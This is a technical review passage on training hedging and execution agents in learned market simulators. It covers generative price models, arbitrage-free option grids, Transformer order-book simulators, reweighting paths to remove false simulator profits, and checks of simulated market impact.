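Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to tell real paths from generated ones and teaching the generator to fool it. Afterwards the developer discards the discriminator and samples by feeding new random numbers to the generator. This approach needs no formula for the probability of a path, so it suits complicated data. Bühler and colleagues decided against a GAN because it needs much more data than their alternative and because the balance between its two networks is sensitive to training settings. With only 250 real paths, the discriminator may also memorise them.

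A normalizing flow uses an invertible function $T$ to turn a uniform random number $u$ into a return. Because $T$ is invertible, the developer can calculate the exact probability density of any recorded return, which is $1/|T'(u)|$ at the $u$ that produces it. Fitting the flow means minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \ln p_\eta(x_{t+1} \mid x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the market state on day $t$, $n$ is the number of days and $\eta$ stands for the network's weights.

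In Wiese and Murray's version, the network divides the possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each. Suppose it divides returns between −4% and +4% into four equal bins and assigns them probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% given today's state. To sample, the simulator draws a uniform number, say 0.30. The first bin accounts for 0.10, and the remaining 0.20 is half of the second bin's 0.40, so the simulated return is halfway through that bin, at −1%. If the recorded return was +1%, fitting raises the probability of the third bin in similar states. Wiese and Murray use much finer bins, but their simulator can't produce a value outside its initial range.

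An exact density also lets a developer compare two flows by the likelihood they assign to days not used in training, which a GAN doesn't allow. Wiese and Murray hold back 20% of their data and stop training early to avoid over-fitting. For daily data, a flow seems a better default than a GAN.

Bühler and colleagues use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each training example into a few numbers, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the example from them. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. To sample, the developer drops the encoder, draws new numbers from a normal distribution and runs the decoder on them.

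What the autoencoder learns is not the returns themselves but a summary of the path called its signature. For a path $X$ over a period from 0 to $T$, the $n$-th term of the signature is

$$\mathbb{X}^n = \int_{0<u_1<\dots<u_n<T} dX_{u_1} \otimes \cdots \otimes dX_{u_n},$$

which adds up products of $n$ moves taken in time order. A single price series has a signature that depends only on its total change, so Bühler and colleagues pair the series with a delayed copy of itself. The first term then gives the total change, and the second-order terms capture the sum of squared changes, a measure of volatility. For example, a path with daily changes of +1%, −1%, +1% and +1% ends up as high as one with four changes of +0.5%, but its squared changes add up to four times as much. Higher terms capture finer details of the path, and a few terms describe most paths well.

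Bühler and colleagues cut twenty years of S&P 500 data into weekly or monthly segments and fit the autoencoder to the logarithms of the signatures. They use logarithms because any output in that form corresponds to some path, while a slightly wrong signature usually corresponds to none. The encoder and decoder each have one hidden layer of 50 units. To turn a generated signature back into prices, they start with random paths, keep those whose signatures are closest to the target, combine and alter them, and repeat. To generate longer histories, they condition each month on the signature of the previous month.

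They tested whether 250 examples were enough by training the autoencoder on 250 monthly paths from a known volatility model, and then on 5,000. The larger set brought no significant improvement. This is encouraging for typical months but weak evidence about crashes, because the similarity test becomes easier to pass as the number of paths falls.

### Option prices without riskless profits

A simulator for hedging with options has to generate a grid of option prices across strikes and maturities each day. Some grids contain a static arbitrage, a fixed portfolio that gives a riskless profit. Suppose calls on the same share with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 cost 7.00, 4.50 and 1.50. A trader can buy the first and last, sell two of the middle one, and receive 0.50. At maturity, the portfolio pays up to 5 if the share ends between 95 and 105 and nothing otherwise, so it cannot lose money. A simulator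 that generates each option price with a small independent error will produce many such grids, and a policy will learn to trade them up to its position limit.

To rule this out, call prices must never be negative, must not fall as maturity lengthens (with interest rates at zero), and must be convex in the strike, which the example violates. Rather than check every grid afterwards, Wiese and Murray generate quantities that satisfy the constraints automatically. These are discrete local volatilities, a grid version of a formula by Bruno Dupire:

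$$\sigma^2(\tau, k) = \frac{2\,\partial_\tau C}{k^2\,\partial_{kk} C}.$$

Here $C$ is the call price, $\tau$ is the maturity and $k$ is the strike. The numerator measures how much a slightly longer maturity adds to the price. The denominator corresponds to the three-strike portfolio above, whose price must not be negative. On a grid, differences between neighbouring options replace the derivatives. Every grid of non-negative discrete local volatilities corresponds to exactly one arbitrage-free grid of option prices, so the simulator can generate the volatilities and then convert them to prices.

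Wiese and Murray use thirteen strikes, from 70% to 130% of the index level, and maturities of 60 and 120 days. Because the resulting 26 volatilities move closely together, an autoencoder can compress them into three numbers. The flow then only has to generate those three numbers and the index, so fitting it on ten years of data is more feasible. But if three numbers and the index drive every simulated option price, a policy can offset nearly all the daily risk of one option with a few others. Real option prices also move for reasons that three numbers don't capture, so the same hedge will leave more risk in the real market than in the simulator.

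The grid moves with the index, so the simulator has to interpolate to follow one option over time. If the index rises from 100 to 102 in a day, a call with a strike of 100 now has a strike at about 98% of the index and one day less to run. Wiese and Murray interpolate linearly between grid prices, which creates no new static arbitrage. For strikes beyond the grid, they interpolate towards the option's value if exercised immediately.

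Under these constraints, an option can still be too cheap on average for the price moves that follow. The next section deals with the false profit this creates.

### One cycle of an order-level simulator

An order-level simulator combines a learned model that generates messages with a matching engine, a program that applies the exchange's rules. The model is often a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it processes messages roughly as a language model processes words. One cycle in a simulator like TradeFM runs as follows.

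1. The simulator encodes the recent messages. Suppose someone offers 750 shares at 182.50, eight seconds after the previous message, when the mid-price is 182.48. TradeFM sorts the price (1.1 basis points above the mid-price), the size and the waiting time into 16 bins each, and records whether the order is a purchase or a sale and whether it is new or a cancellation. There are 16 × 16 × 16 × 2 × 2 = 16,384 possible combinations, and this one is number 6,011. Some models also encode the order book.

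2. The model assigns a probability to each possible next message, and the simulator draws one. Suppose it draws the offer above.

3. The simulator converts the number back into an order and passes it to the matching engine. If the best bid is 182.46 and 250 shares are already on sale at 182.50, the new offer joins the queue behind them.

4. When it is the agent's turn, the policy observes the book and chooses an order. Suppose it buys 1,200 shares at the market price. The matching engine fills 250 from the older offer, 750 from the new one and 200 from the next level, at 182.52. If some shares remain at 182.52, the mid-price rises to 182.49.

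5. The simulator adds the agent's order to the recent messages, drops the oldest if the history is full, and returns to the first step.

The matching engine produces the mechanical impact of the purchase, and any further reaction has to come from the model. If sellers in the training data usually refilled the book after large purchases, the model should now assign a higher probability to new offers. If the developer skips the fifth step for the agent's order, the model can react to the order only through its effect on the model's other inputs.

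### Four order-level models

*Learning to Simulate Realistic Limit Order Book Markets from Data as a World Agent* (Coletta, Moulin and colleagues, 2022) replaces a population of hand-written traders with a single "world agent" that generates everyone's orders. The agent is a GAN conditioned on nine summaries of the market, such as the spread between the best bid and ask, the imbalance between buyers and sellers, and recent returns. Coletta and colleagues' 2021 model generated only new limit orders, which are about half of real activity. Without cancellations or market orders, its simulated book grew exponentially.

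Coletta and colleagues also addressed the compounding errors described in the previous section. During training, they ran the model for several steps on its own output and used the discriminator to evaluate the resulting market states as well as the orders. They lengthened these runs as the model improved. This lets the model learn to recover from its own mistakes, which training only on recorded histories doesn't teach.

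The next three models are much larger. Zhang and colleagues describe MarS (2025) as a pair of models, one for individual orders and one for broader patterns in batches of orders. TradeFM, from February 2026, generates orders for over 9,000 US shares without taking the order book as input. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues defend this choice by noting that it matches what a single market participant can observe. M3, from August 2026, starts each rollout from the ten best price levels on each side of the book, then generates messages.

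| | World Agent | MarS | TradeFM | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3–4 days for each of four US shares | About 500 Chinese shares | 10.7 billion messages, over 9,000 US shares, 2024 | 31.9 billion messages, 800 Chinese shares, 2024–25 |
| Model | GAN | About 1 billion parameters | 524 million parameters | Up to 1.27 billion parameters |
| Market input | Nine summaries, updated at every step | Full order book | Past messages, price change since the open | Starting book, past messages |
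| Output | New, market and cancel orders | Orders and batches of orders | New orders and cancellations | New orders and cancellations |
| Tests include | Order flow, returns, reaction to large orders | "What-if" experiments | Order flow, returns, other countries | Returns, short-term forecasts, reaction to large orders |

The table doesn't show which model is best, because developers trained the models on different markets and tested them differently. Zhang and colleagues left MarS and TradeFM out of their comparison because those trained models aren't public. M3 is the most practical starting point of the three large models, at least for Chinese shares, because Zhang and colleagues have released it.

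Some of the simulators' failures would also matter for training. The World Agent placed too many limit orders close to the best price. TradeFM outperformed an older statistical model in most comparisons but did worse on the bid-ask spread by both measures, and the spread is a direct cost to an execution policy. M3 came closest to the real distribution of returns over 10 to 60 seconds, but over two minutes a baseline that places random orders beat it on one of the two measures. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues describe training agents in TradeFM as future work, so its realism scores are not yet evidence that it produces good policies.

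### What the design choices cost

A dataset with billions of messages can still contain few market-wide events. TradeFM's training and test data together cover 1.9 million share-date pairs, but only 368 dates. If the whole market falls on one of those dates, the fall appears in the data for thousands of shares, but it is still a single event. The model therefore learns a great deal about how a typical order book refills but little about how books behave in a crisis.

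Zhang and colleagues trained M3 at five sizes on four amounts of data and fitted the prediction error as

$$L(N, D) = 5.37 + \frac{1.60}{N^{0.38}} + \frac{1.00}{D^{0.31}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in millions and $D$ is the number of training messages in billions. For their largest model, the formula implies that doubling the data would reduce the error nearly three times as much as doubling the parameters. More data from the same market, however, mostly means older data. Rules and trading programs change, so a developer has to weigh the extra examples against the risk of learning behaviour that no longer exists. In TradeFM's tests, the errors stayed roughly stable over the nine months after its training data ended, which suggests that yearly retraining may be enough in ordinary conditions. Retraining is also expensive. One full training run took three data-centre graphics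 processors about three weeks.

The way a simulator encodes prices can also introduce errors. TradeFM records each price relative to the current mid-price, which makes cheap and expensive shares comparable. But in a rollout the mid-price is itself simulated, so one misplaced order shifts the reference point for the next. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by encoding recorded orders with a similar scheme and decoding them again. When they used the true mid-price, 77% of orders came back at exactly the right price, but only 31% did with the simulated mid-price, and the worst 1% were then off by at least 764 ticks (the smallest price steps). M3 measures prices from the day's opening price and learns its own set of 32,768 message types. This cut the 764 ticks to 28, but a third of orders still landed more than one tick from the right price, which is more than the whole profit for a policy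 that tries to earn a one-tick spread.

Encoding also limits what the model can learn about large orders. TradeFM puts every order above the 99th percentile of size into the same bin, and M3 caps sizes at the 99.5th percentile. If the cutoff is 5,000 shares, the model receives the same message whether the agent buys 6,000 or 60,000. The matching engine still removes the right number of shares from the book, but the simulated traders' response can't depend on the full size. This adds to the problem of rare large orders described in the previous section.

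TradeFM and M3 both read at most 1,024 messages at a time. If a policy trades a popular share over half an hour, its first purchase drops out of the model's input within minutes and then affects the model's predictions only through inputs such as the price level. M3 also encodes the order book only once, at the start of the rollout. Zhang and colleagues reason that the starting book and every message since then determine the current book. Once old messages drop out, the model can no longer work out the current book, and the starting book becomes outdated. The World Agent avoids this by recalculating its summaries after every order, but its nine summaries contain far less detail. A longer history would help, but a Transformer's computation grows faster than the length of its input.

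M3's matching engine also simplifies the exchange. It records the total volume at each price but, unlike TradeFM's engine, not each order's place in the queue. This matters little for a policy that uses only market orders, but a policy that uses limit orders can't learn how long they will take to fill, because that depends on their place in the queue.

Conditioning variables let the developer choose what kind of market to simulate. Bühler and colleagues condition on the current volatility, the index level or the previous path, and TradeFM conditions on how heavily the share trades. Each added variable leaves less data for each condition. If a developer divides 250 monthly paths into five levels of volatility, each level has only 50, and the most volatile months probably come from a few crises.

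The sampling temperature changes how often rare messages appear. At temperature $\tau$, the simulator replaces each probability $p_i$ with one proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$. If three messages have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the rarest to 0.01%, while 1.5 raises it to 3.9%. A low temperature therefore produces a calmer market in which a policy can take more risk than it should. A temperature of 1 keeps the fitted probabilities and is the natural starting point. TradeFM also changes the fitted probabilities by lowering those of messages that have already appeared in the recent history. Language models use this adjustment to avoid repetition, but real traders repeatedly send the same common orders, so a developer should check how it changes spreads and volumes before training in such a simulator.

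Finally, a large model is slow. If a graphics processor could generate 10,000 messages a second across many parallel rollouts, a million rollouts of 1,024 messages each would take 28 hours. At its reported speed, Jerome and Savani's hand-specified simulator would finish a million of its simpler rollouts in about three minutes. Smaller models narrow this gap. A 366-million-parameter model needs less than a third of the computation per message that the largest one does, and its prediction error is only about 1% higher by M3's formula. Prediction error doesn't fully measure the quality of a rollout, but a developer could reasonably train in the smaller model and check the result in the larger one.

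## Removing false profits from simulated prices

The option grids in the previous section contain no riskless profits, but a simulated option can still be too cheap, on average, for the price moves that follow. An agent can then make money on average by buying the option and offsetting the share-price risk. This is a statistical arbitrage, a strategy that starts from an empty portfolio and has a positive expected profit after costs. Such a profit lowers the measured risk of a hedged position, so a hedging agent trained in this simulator learns a mixture of a true hedge and a bet on the simulator's drift.

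Some of this drift is real. Buehler and colleagues, in *Learning Risk-Neutral Implied Volatility Dynamics* (2021), note that sellers of put options, which pay out when the price ends below the strike, earn a premium on average for bearing the risk of a crash, and that a model trained on the S&P 500 from 2015 to 2021 may learn that buying calls is a winning strategy. They think a bank should not rely on the simulator's estimate of the size or persistence of such patterns, even though they don't consider the patterns statistically wrong. As in the earlier example, even ten years of prices give a poor estimate of drift.

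### How the hedge and the bet combine

Suppose a share costs 100 and will rise by 1 with probability 0.55 or fall by 1 with probability 0.45. A bank has sold a call with a strike of 100, so it owes 1 after a rise and nothing after a fall. Trading is free. Holding half a share is a perfect hedge, because the bank then loses 0.50 in both cases, before counting the premium.

Let the agent maximise expected exponential utility, $u(x) = (1 - e^{-\lambda x})/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is its risk aversion, here 1. If it holds $a$ shares, it has to minimise $0.55\,e^{1-a} + 0.45\,e^{a}$, which gives

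$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.60.$$

An agent with nothing to hedge would minimise $0.55\,e^{-a} + 0.45\,e^{a}$ and hold 0.10 shares. The bank's agent therefore holds 0.60 shares, of which 0.50 are the hedge and 0.10 are the same bet.

With exponential utility and no trading costs, this split is exact in any market. Let $G(a)$ be the trading gain from strategy $a$, and let $a_0$ be the best strategy for an agent with no position. Any strategy can be written as $b + a_0$, and because gains add up,

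$$E\big[e^{-\lambda(-Z + G(b + a_0))}\big] = E\big[e^{-\lambda G(a_0)}\, e^{-\lambda(-Z + G(b))}\big],$$

where $Z$ is what the bank owes. The factor $e^{-\lambda G(a_0)}$ does not depend on $b$ or on the option, so it acts as a weight on each path. Choosing $b$ is then an ordinary hedging problem on reweighted paths, and the full strategy is that hedge plus $a_0$. The bet is the same whichever option the bank has sold. Trading costs make the split approximate, because a hedging trade and a betting trade in opposite directions partly cancel and save costs.

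### Detecting the bet

To detect the bet, a developer can train an agent with no position and measure its profit on fresh rollouts. If the simulator contains no statistical arbitrage, the best such agent does not trade. In the one-step example, the agent's expected profit is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging over 10,000 fresh rollouts gives a standard error of 0.001, which is small enough to detect the profit.

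The agent has to be able to trade options as well as the share. In one market state of Wiese and Murray's simulator, the index was expected to gain only 0.004% a day, or about 1% a year, but a 60-day call with its strike at the current index level was expected to gain 2.21% of its price in one day. The best strategy was to buy options and sell the index against them, which profits from large moves in either direction. Wiese and Murray explain that this worked because option prices implied a yearly volatility of 21% to 23%, while the simulated index had a volatility of 25.4%.

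Their interpolation between strikes may matter more. *DYSANOS Generative Dynamic Smooth Arbitrage-free Non-parametric Option Surfaces* (2026) notes that linear interpolation gives an option between two grid strikes the highest price that avoids static arbitrage. An agent buys the call at a grid strike, but once the index moves, the call lies between grid strikes and its simulated price is too high. With strikes 5% apart, the Black-Scholes formula implies that after a 1% rise in the index, the simulated price is too high by nearly 2% of what the agent paid. The volatility gap is worth only about 0.35% a day. Interpolating between maturities probably offsets part of the error, but much of this drift may still come from how the simulator calculates prices rather than from the market.

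### Reweighting the paths

In *Learning to Remove the Drift* (2021), Buehler and colleagues propose removing false profits by changing the probability of each simulated path while leaving the simulated prices unchanged.

1. Generate a large set of paths.
2. Train an agent with no position to find the strategy $a^*$ with the highest expected utility.
3. Weight each path by the agent's marginal utility at the end of it. This is the value of one more unit of profit, and it is lower on paths where the strategy has already earned a lot. For exponential utility with $\lambda = 1$, path $i$ out of $N$ gets the weight

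$$w_i = \frac{e^{-G_i(a^*)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{-G_j(a^*)}}.$$

4. Train a new agent with no position on the weighted paths and check that it finds no profit.
5. Train the hedging agent on the weighted paths.

In the one-step example, the bet of 0.10 shares gains or loses 0.10, so marginal utility is about 0.90 after a rise and 1.11 after a fall. Multiplying these values by the original probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gives 0.4975 for each outcome, which rescales to 0.5. With the new probabilities, an agent that starts with no position doesn't take one, and the bank's agent holds exactly half a share. Doubling the risk aversion would halve the bet but leave the weights unchanged.

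The method works in general because no small extra trade can improve on the best strategy. A small purchase of an instrument whose price changes by $\Delta H$ alters expected utility in proportion to $E[u'(G(a^*))\,\Delta H]$, so this quantity must be zero for every instrument at every date and in every state. The expected price change under the new weights is proportional to this quantity, so it is zero too. A price with no expected change is a martingale, and probabilities that make every price a martingale are called a risk-neutral measure. Many sets of weights could remove the drift, but the ones from exponential utility change the original probabilities $p$ the least, as measured by the relative entropy $\sum q \ln(q/p)$, where $q$ are the new probabilities.

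### The drift that trading costs allow

With trading costs, a small drift isn't worth betting on, so the weights don't have to remove all of it. Let $H_t$ be an instrument's mid-price at time $t$, $H_T$ its final value, and $\gamma_t^+$ and $\gamma_t^-$ the costs of buying and selling a small quantity. Buehler and colleagues prove that no statistical arbitrage remains exactly when, for every instrument and in every state $s_t$,

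$$H_t - \gamma_t^- \;\le\; E_Q[H_T \mid s_t] \;\le\; H_t + \gamma_t^+,$$

where $E_Q$ is the expectation under the new weights. They call such weights a near-martingale measure.

If trading the share in the example costs 0.04, the bet shrinks to 0.06 shares and the new probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. The expected gain falls from 0.10 to 0.04, which equals the cost. If trading cost 0.10 or more, the agent would not bet and the probabilities would stay at 0.55 and 0.45.

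The remaining drift can distort a hedge. An agent that hedges the call with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 buys 0.50 shares, as if trading were free, because the drift offsets the cost of buying. If the true drift is zero, the best holding at that cost is 0.46 shares. Buehler and colleagues recommend using trading costs below the real ones when searching for the arbitrage, to leave a margin for numerical error. This also reduces the distortion.

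### The digital-option experiment

Buehler and colleagues first applied the method to a linear model fitted to the Eurostoxx 50 index and its options. They generated 100,000 thirty-day paths and set the trading cost to 0.001 per unit. After reweighting, the expected gains on calls and puts were within that cost. A new agent trained on the weighted paths made gains centred on zero. However, the researchers doubled the trading cost for this check, which makes it lenient because higher costs eliminate small arbitrages on their own.

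Buehler and colleagues' second simulator was a GAN. The bank had sold a digital call option, which pays a fixed amount if the price ends above the strike and nothing otherwise. It could hedge with the underlying asset and with calls struck at the current price that had 20 or 40 days to expiry. The researchers trained an agent with no position and calculated the path weights from its gains. They then trained one agent to hedge the digital option on the original paths and another on the weighted paths, and compared the two under the original probabilities.

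The agent trained on weighted paths had less extreme results. When Buehler and colleagues subtracted the no-position agent's trades from those of the agent trained on the original paths, the two distributions of results matched closely. This is good evidence that the two agents differed mainly in the bet, as the formula predicts.

They also imitated a real market that differs from the simulator by changing the path probabilities in ways that hurt the original agent's bet, with relative entropies of 0.05 and 0.5. The original agent's results became much worse, while those of the agent trained on weighted paths hardly changed. This supports the claim that reweighting protects against errors in drift, but it doesn't show that the hedge is robust to other errors, such as a wrong frequency of large moves.

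The changes were also sizeable. For a normal distribution, a relative entropy of 0.05 corresponds to shifting the mean by about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.5 to shifting it by a full one. If a share's drift is estimated from ten years of data, an error of one standard error shifts the mean return over a thirty-day hedge by only 0.11 standard deviations. Ordinary estimation error in the drift of one share would therefore do less damage than either test suggests, although the errors in option prices may be larger.

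### Building the property into the simulator

Wiese and Murray train a simulator that generates risk-neutral prices directly. They start with the normalizing flow from the previous section, fitted to real data. For each recorded day $t$, they generate $N$ possible next days, find the best one-day bet and calculate the weights $w$ from it. They then fit a second flow $q_\theta$ by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w\big(x_{t+1}^{(j)} \mid x_t\big)\,\ln q_\theta\big(x_{t+1}^{(j)} \mid x_t\big),$$

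where $x_t$ is the market on day $t$ and $T$ is the number of days. The second flow generates prices that need no weights. Wiese and Murray compared the average daily price changes of the two simulators over 262,144 samples each:

| Size of expected daily change | Index | 60-day call | 120-day call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 0.0041% | 2.21% | 1.21% |
| Risk-neutral simulator | 0.0019% | 0.0027% | 0.0156% |

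The sampling error is roughly 0.003% for the index and 0.04% for the 60-day call. The calls clearly no longer drift, while the index had no measurable drift in either simulator.

Working one day at a time has two advantages. Finding the best one-day bet is a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably, whereas a neural network that searches over whole paths may miss the best strategy. One-day weights also stay more even. If returns are normal and the best bet has a yearly Sharpe ratio of $s$, then $N$ weighted paths of $T$ years are about as informative as $N e^{-s^2 T}$ unweighted ones. With a Sharpe ratio of 5, 100,000 thirty-day paths are about as informative as 5,000 unweighted ones, so a bank estimating its worst 1% of outcomes effectively has about 50 relevant paths instead of 1,000.

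Path reweighting has the advantage of working with any simulator free of static arbitrage, and Buehler and colleagues include trading costs, which Wiese and Murray leave out. But *GROMM* (2026), a more recent paper on risk-neutral option simulators, describes path reweighting as numerically challenging when the agent can trade many options. Wiese and Murray's results don't show whether their approach works better with many options, because they removed the drift of only three instruments, the index and two calls, and calls with other strikes may still have drift. Wiese and Murray's weights also come from recorded market states, so drift could return when a rollout reaches a state unlike those recorded.

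### Errors that remain

Reweighting can only change how often existing paths occur, so it can't create a fall of more than 15% if no simulated path contains one.

If the agent can trade only shares and their returns are normal, reweighting removes the drift but leaves the volatility unchanged, even if it is wrong. When the agent can also trade options, reweighting moves the simulated volatility towards the level that option prices imply. Buehler and colleagues simulated a share with a volatility of 15% and priced its options for a volatility of 20%, and reweighting favoured the more volatile paths. In Wiese and Murray's simulator, where options were cheap, reweighting made large index moves rarer. Reweighting makes the volatility and option prices consistent, but it doesn't show which was wrong. If the original volatility was right and the simulated option prices were too low, the hedging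 agent then trains in a market that is too calm.

The method also depends on how well the search in step 2 works. Suppose the strategy it finds has an expected $e^{-G}$ that is higher than the lowest possible value by a fraction $\epsilon$. Buehler and colleagues prove that the remaining arbitrage is worth at most $\ln(1+\epsilon)/\lambda$ to an agent with risk aversion $\lambda$. But in the one-step example without costs, an agent that never trades is within 0.5% of the optimum, so a search with an error of 1% could miss the whole arbitrage. The developer also doesn't know $\epsilon$, because the optimum is unknown. It is therefore sensible to repeat step 4 with several differently designed agents, on fresh paths and at trading costs no higher than those in the original search.

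The simulator has to rule out static arbitrage first. Otherwise, the agent can increase a riskless profit without limit, and the search fails because no best strategy exists from which to calculate weights.

### Real premiums and the choice of risk measure

Removing the drift also removes premiums that exist in the real market. Suppose a put costs 2.00 and pays 1.60 on average, because buyers accept a loss in return for protection. After reweighting, its average payoff is 2.00, so the hedging agent treats the protection as free. In the real market, each put has an expected cost of 0.40. The agent may buy more puts than it should, when a cheaper hedge with shares would have been nearly as good. Before accepting the hedge, a bank should also calculate the hedge's expected cost under the original probabilities.

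Another way to discourage the bet is to choose a risk measure that puts more weight on losses. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained agents to hedge a 63-day call in a model fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The agents minimised expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, with different cutoffs for which outcomes counted as the worst. The researchers compared each agent with delta hedging, the textbook strategy in which the number of shares held equals the sensitivity of the option price to the share price.

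| Risk measure | Correlation with delta hedge | Average profit of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Worst half of outcomes | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| Worst 15% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Worst 5% | 0.97 | −0.37 |

An average profit of 1.37 is large for an option priced at 3.16. An agent that minimised its average loss over the worst half of outcomes had mostly stopped hedging and was betting on the index, whose fitted drift was about 15% a year. With 20% volatility, a drift estimated from five years of data has a standard error of 9%.

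François and colleagues suspect that removing statistical arbitrage might not prevent such speculation. Their definition of statistical arbitrage requires negative risk, and the difference between this agent's trades and the delta hedge did not qualify because its risk was slightly positive, at 0.07. But they did not test drift removal, which would eliminate the average profit of 1.37 if it worked. The Heston experiment in the first section supports this view, because an agent with the same risk measure stayed close to the textbook hedge in a market without drift.

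*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) found no evidence of statistical arbitrage in its agents, so hedging agents don't always learn a noticeable bet. However, it used the same kind of test, in which positive risk counts as evidence against a bet. The worst-half agent would pass that test despite its average profit of 1.37, so a developer should check the average profit too.

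*Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026) changes the objective differently, by rewarding an agent for matching the option's payoff. François and colleagues also suggest risk measures that give no credit for gains, though they expect these to make the strategy less profitable. A strict risk measure alone may still leave some incentive to bet, because a hedge usually leaves some risk. Adding a small independent bet to that risk raises expected profit in proportion to the bet's size, but raises risk only in proportion to the square of its size. A bank that distrusts its simulator's drift therefore has good reason to use both a strict risk measure and reweighting.

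### When the aim is profit

A trader seeking profit cannot train an agent on the reweighted paths. Every strategy that starts with no position has an expected profit of zero or less on them, so the agent would learn not to trade. Reweighting removes real and false signals alike and offers no way to tell them apart. The no-position agent can still help such a trader check the simulator. If that agent earns far more than any real fund has earned in the same market, the simulator is probably wrong.

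A bank that wants to collect a real premium can train the hedge on reweighted paths and then decide on the bet separately, with a position limit for the bet alone. In the one-step example, it would hold half a share as a hedge and then ask whether the evidence for a 55% chance of a rise justifies buying another tenth of a share. With exponential utility and no trading costs, the bank loses nothing by separating the two decisions, because the best hedge plus the best bet is the best combined strategy.

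The method assumes that the agent's trades do not change the simulated paths. Buehler and colleagues can include a temporary price impact as a trading cost that rises with the size of the trade. A lasting impact is harder to include because it changes the prices of the agent's later trades. The combined gain from the hedge and the bet then no longer equals the sum of their separate gains, so the method cannot be applied directly to an order-level simulator that responds to the agent's orders.

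## Checking how the simulated market reacts to the agent's orders

Researchers usually check how an order-level simulator responds to an agent's orders by placing test orders in it and comparing the average price response with measurements of real metaorders. Comparing simulated histories with recorded ones doesn't reveal errors in this response, because the recorded histories don't contain the agent's orders.

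### Why recorded orders can mislead

Traders' reasons for trading often move the price too. Suppose each purchase of a certain size raises the price by 2 basis points, and half of the recorded purchases came from traders who had spotted good news that was going to raise the price by another 6 basis points anyway. On average, the price rose 5 basis points after a recorded purchase, and a simulator fitted to the record will reproduce that average. But if the agent buys because a pension fund has new contributions to invest, its purchase raises the real price by only 2 basis points.

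The simulator will instead understate the impact if past traders saved their large orders for favourable moments. Suppose buying a block of 10,000 shares moves the price by 5 basis points when a large seller is present and by 20 otherwise, and traders placed 90% of their blocks when they knew one was present. The average recorded impact is 6.5 basis points. If a policy can't tell when the seller is present and trades with one there half of the time, its blocks will move the price by 12.5 basis points on average. Adding the order book to the simulator's inputs corrects this only if the seller's shares are visible in the book.

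*Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) ranks the claims a financial model can support by the evidence they need. The weakest is a forecast, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$. Next is a conditional simulation, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives what usually followed an action in the record. Third is off-policy evaluation, which uses the results of past actions to estimate how a new policy would have performed. The strongest claim concerns an intervention, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a_t))$, where $do$ means that someone set the action from outside, regardless of why past traders chose it. In the news example, the conditional simulation gives 5 basis points and the intervention gives 2.

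Training requires simulating an intervention, meaning how the market responds when the agent places an order. Fitting a simulator to recorded orders gives only a conditional simulation, meaning what tended to follow similar orders in the data. Raman and colleagues warn that a model conditioned on actions can reproduce these associations without identifying the effect of any action. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments, but this point is standard in causal inference.

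One remedy they mention is randomised action. A firm could decide at random whether to buy or sell a small amount, then average the price moves that follow. If the price typically moves by 20 basis points in the ten minutes after an order, the firm needs about 3,600 orders to measure an impact of 1 basis point with a standard error of a third of a basis point.

Other traders usually see the agent's order but not who placed it or why, so they should react as they would to anyone's, and a simulator can learn that reaction from recorded data. Separating that reaction from the rest of the original trader's metaorder is much harder. Suppose that 12 of the 20 market orders after a recorded purchase are also purchases, instead of the usual 10, because the same trader placed two extra ones. When the agent buys once and stops, the simulator still generates the two extra purchases, which push the price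 up further even though nobody in the real market would have placed them.

### The square-root law and the later recovery

The measured average impact of real metaorders in shares, futures and currencies fits the square-root law, the approximation $I \approx Y\sigma_d\sqrt{Q/V_d}$ given earlier. Its exponent of about 0.5 means that an order four times as large has twice the impact. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the measured amplitude $Y$ at about 0.5, so the block of 1% of the day's volume in the earlier example would move the price by 0.1% instead of 0.2%. After the trader stops, the impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the length of the execution. By ten times that length it falls to about half, which would leave 0.05% in this example.

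The law and the recovery have a common explanation. Each child order (one of the small orders that make up the metaorder) pushes the price, and the push fades as other traders refill the book. Suppose each push starts at 1 and has faded to $1/\sqrt{k}$ by the time of the $k$-th order, counting from the one that caused it. After $N$ child orders, the price has moved by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \approx 2\sqrt{N}.$$

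The exact sums are 8.6 for 25 child orders and 18.6 for 100, so four times as many orders have slightly more than twice the impact. If the pushes never faded, the impacts would be 25 and 100.

This simple rule makes the price recover too much, because only 41% of the peak remains after one further execution time and 15% after ten. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II*, use slower fading but give later child orders a weaker push. If a metaorder starts at time 0, the effect at time $t$ of a child order executed at time $t'$ is roughly proportional to

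$$(t')^{-(1/2-g)}\,(t-t')^{-g}.$$

The peak still grows with the square root of the number of child orders. With the central value of $g = 0.25$, the formula implies that 71% of the peak remains after one execution time and 44% after ten, close to the measurements.

Brokers' records show which orders belong together, but a developer without them may still be able to estimate the square-root law. Maitrier and colleagues grouped anonymous trades from an artificial market into made-up metaorders and recovered the law, which supports an earlier proposal to do the same with public data. But the law averages over traders who had reasons to trade, so it may include some price moves they foresaw. It is a good test of whether simulated impact has roughly the right size and shape, but it doesn't give the exact effect of one agent's order.

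### Injecting metaorders into five generators

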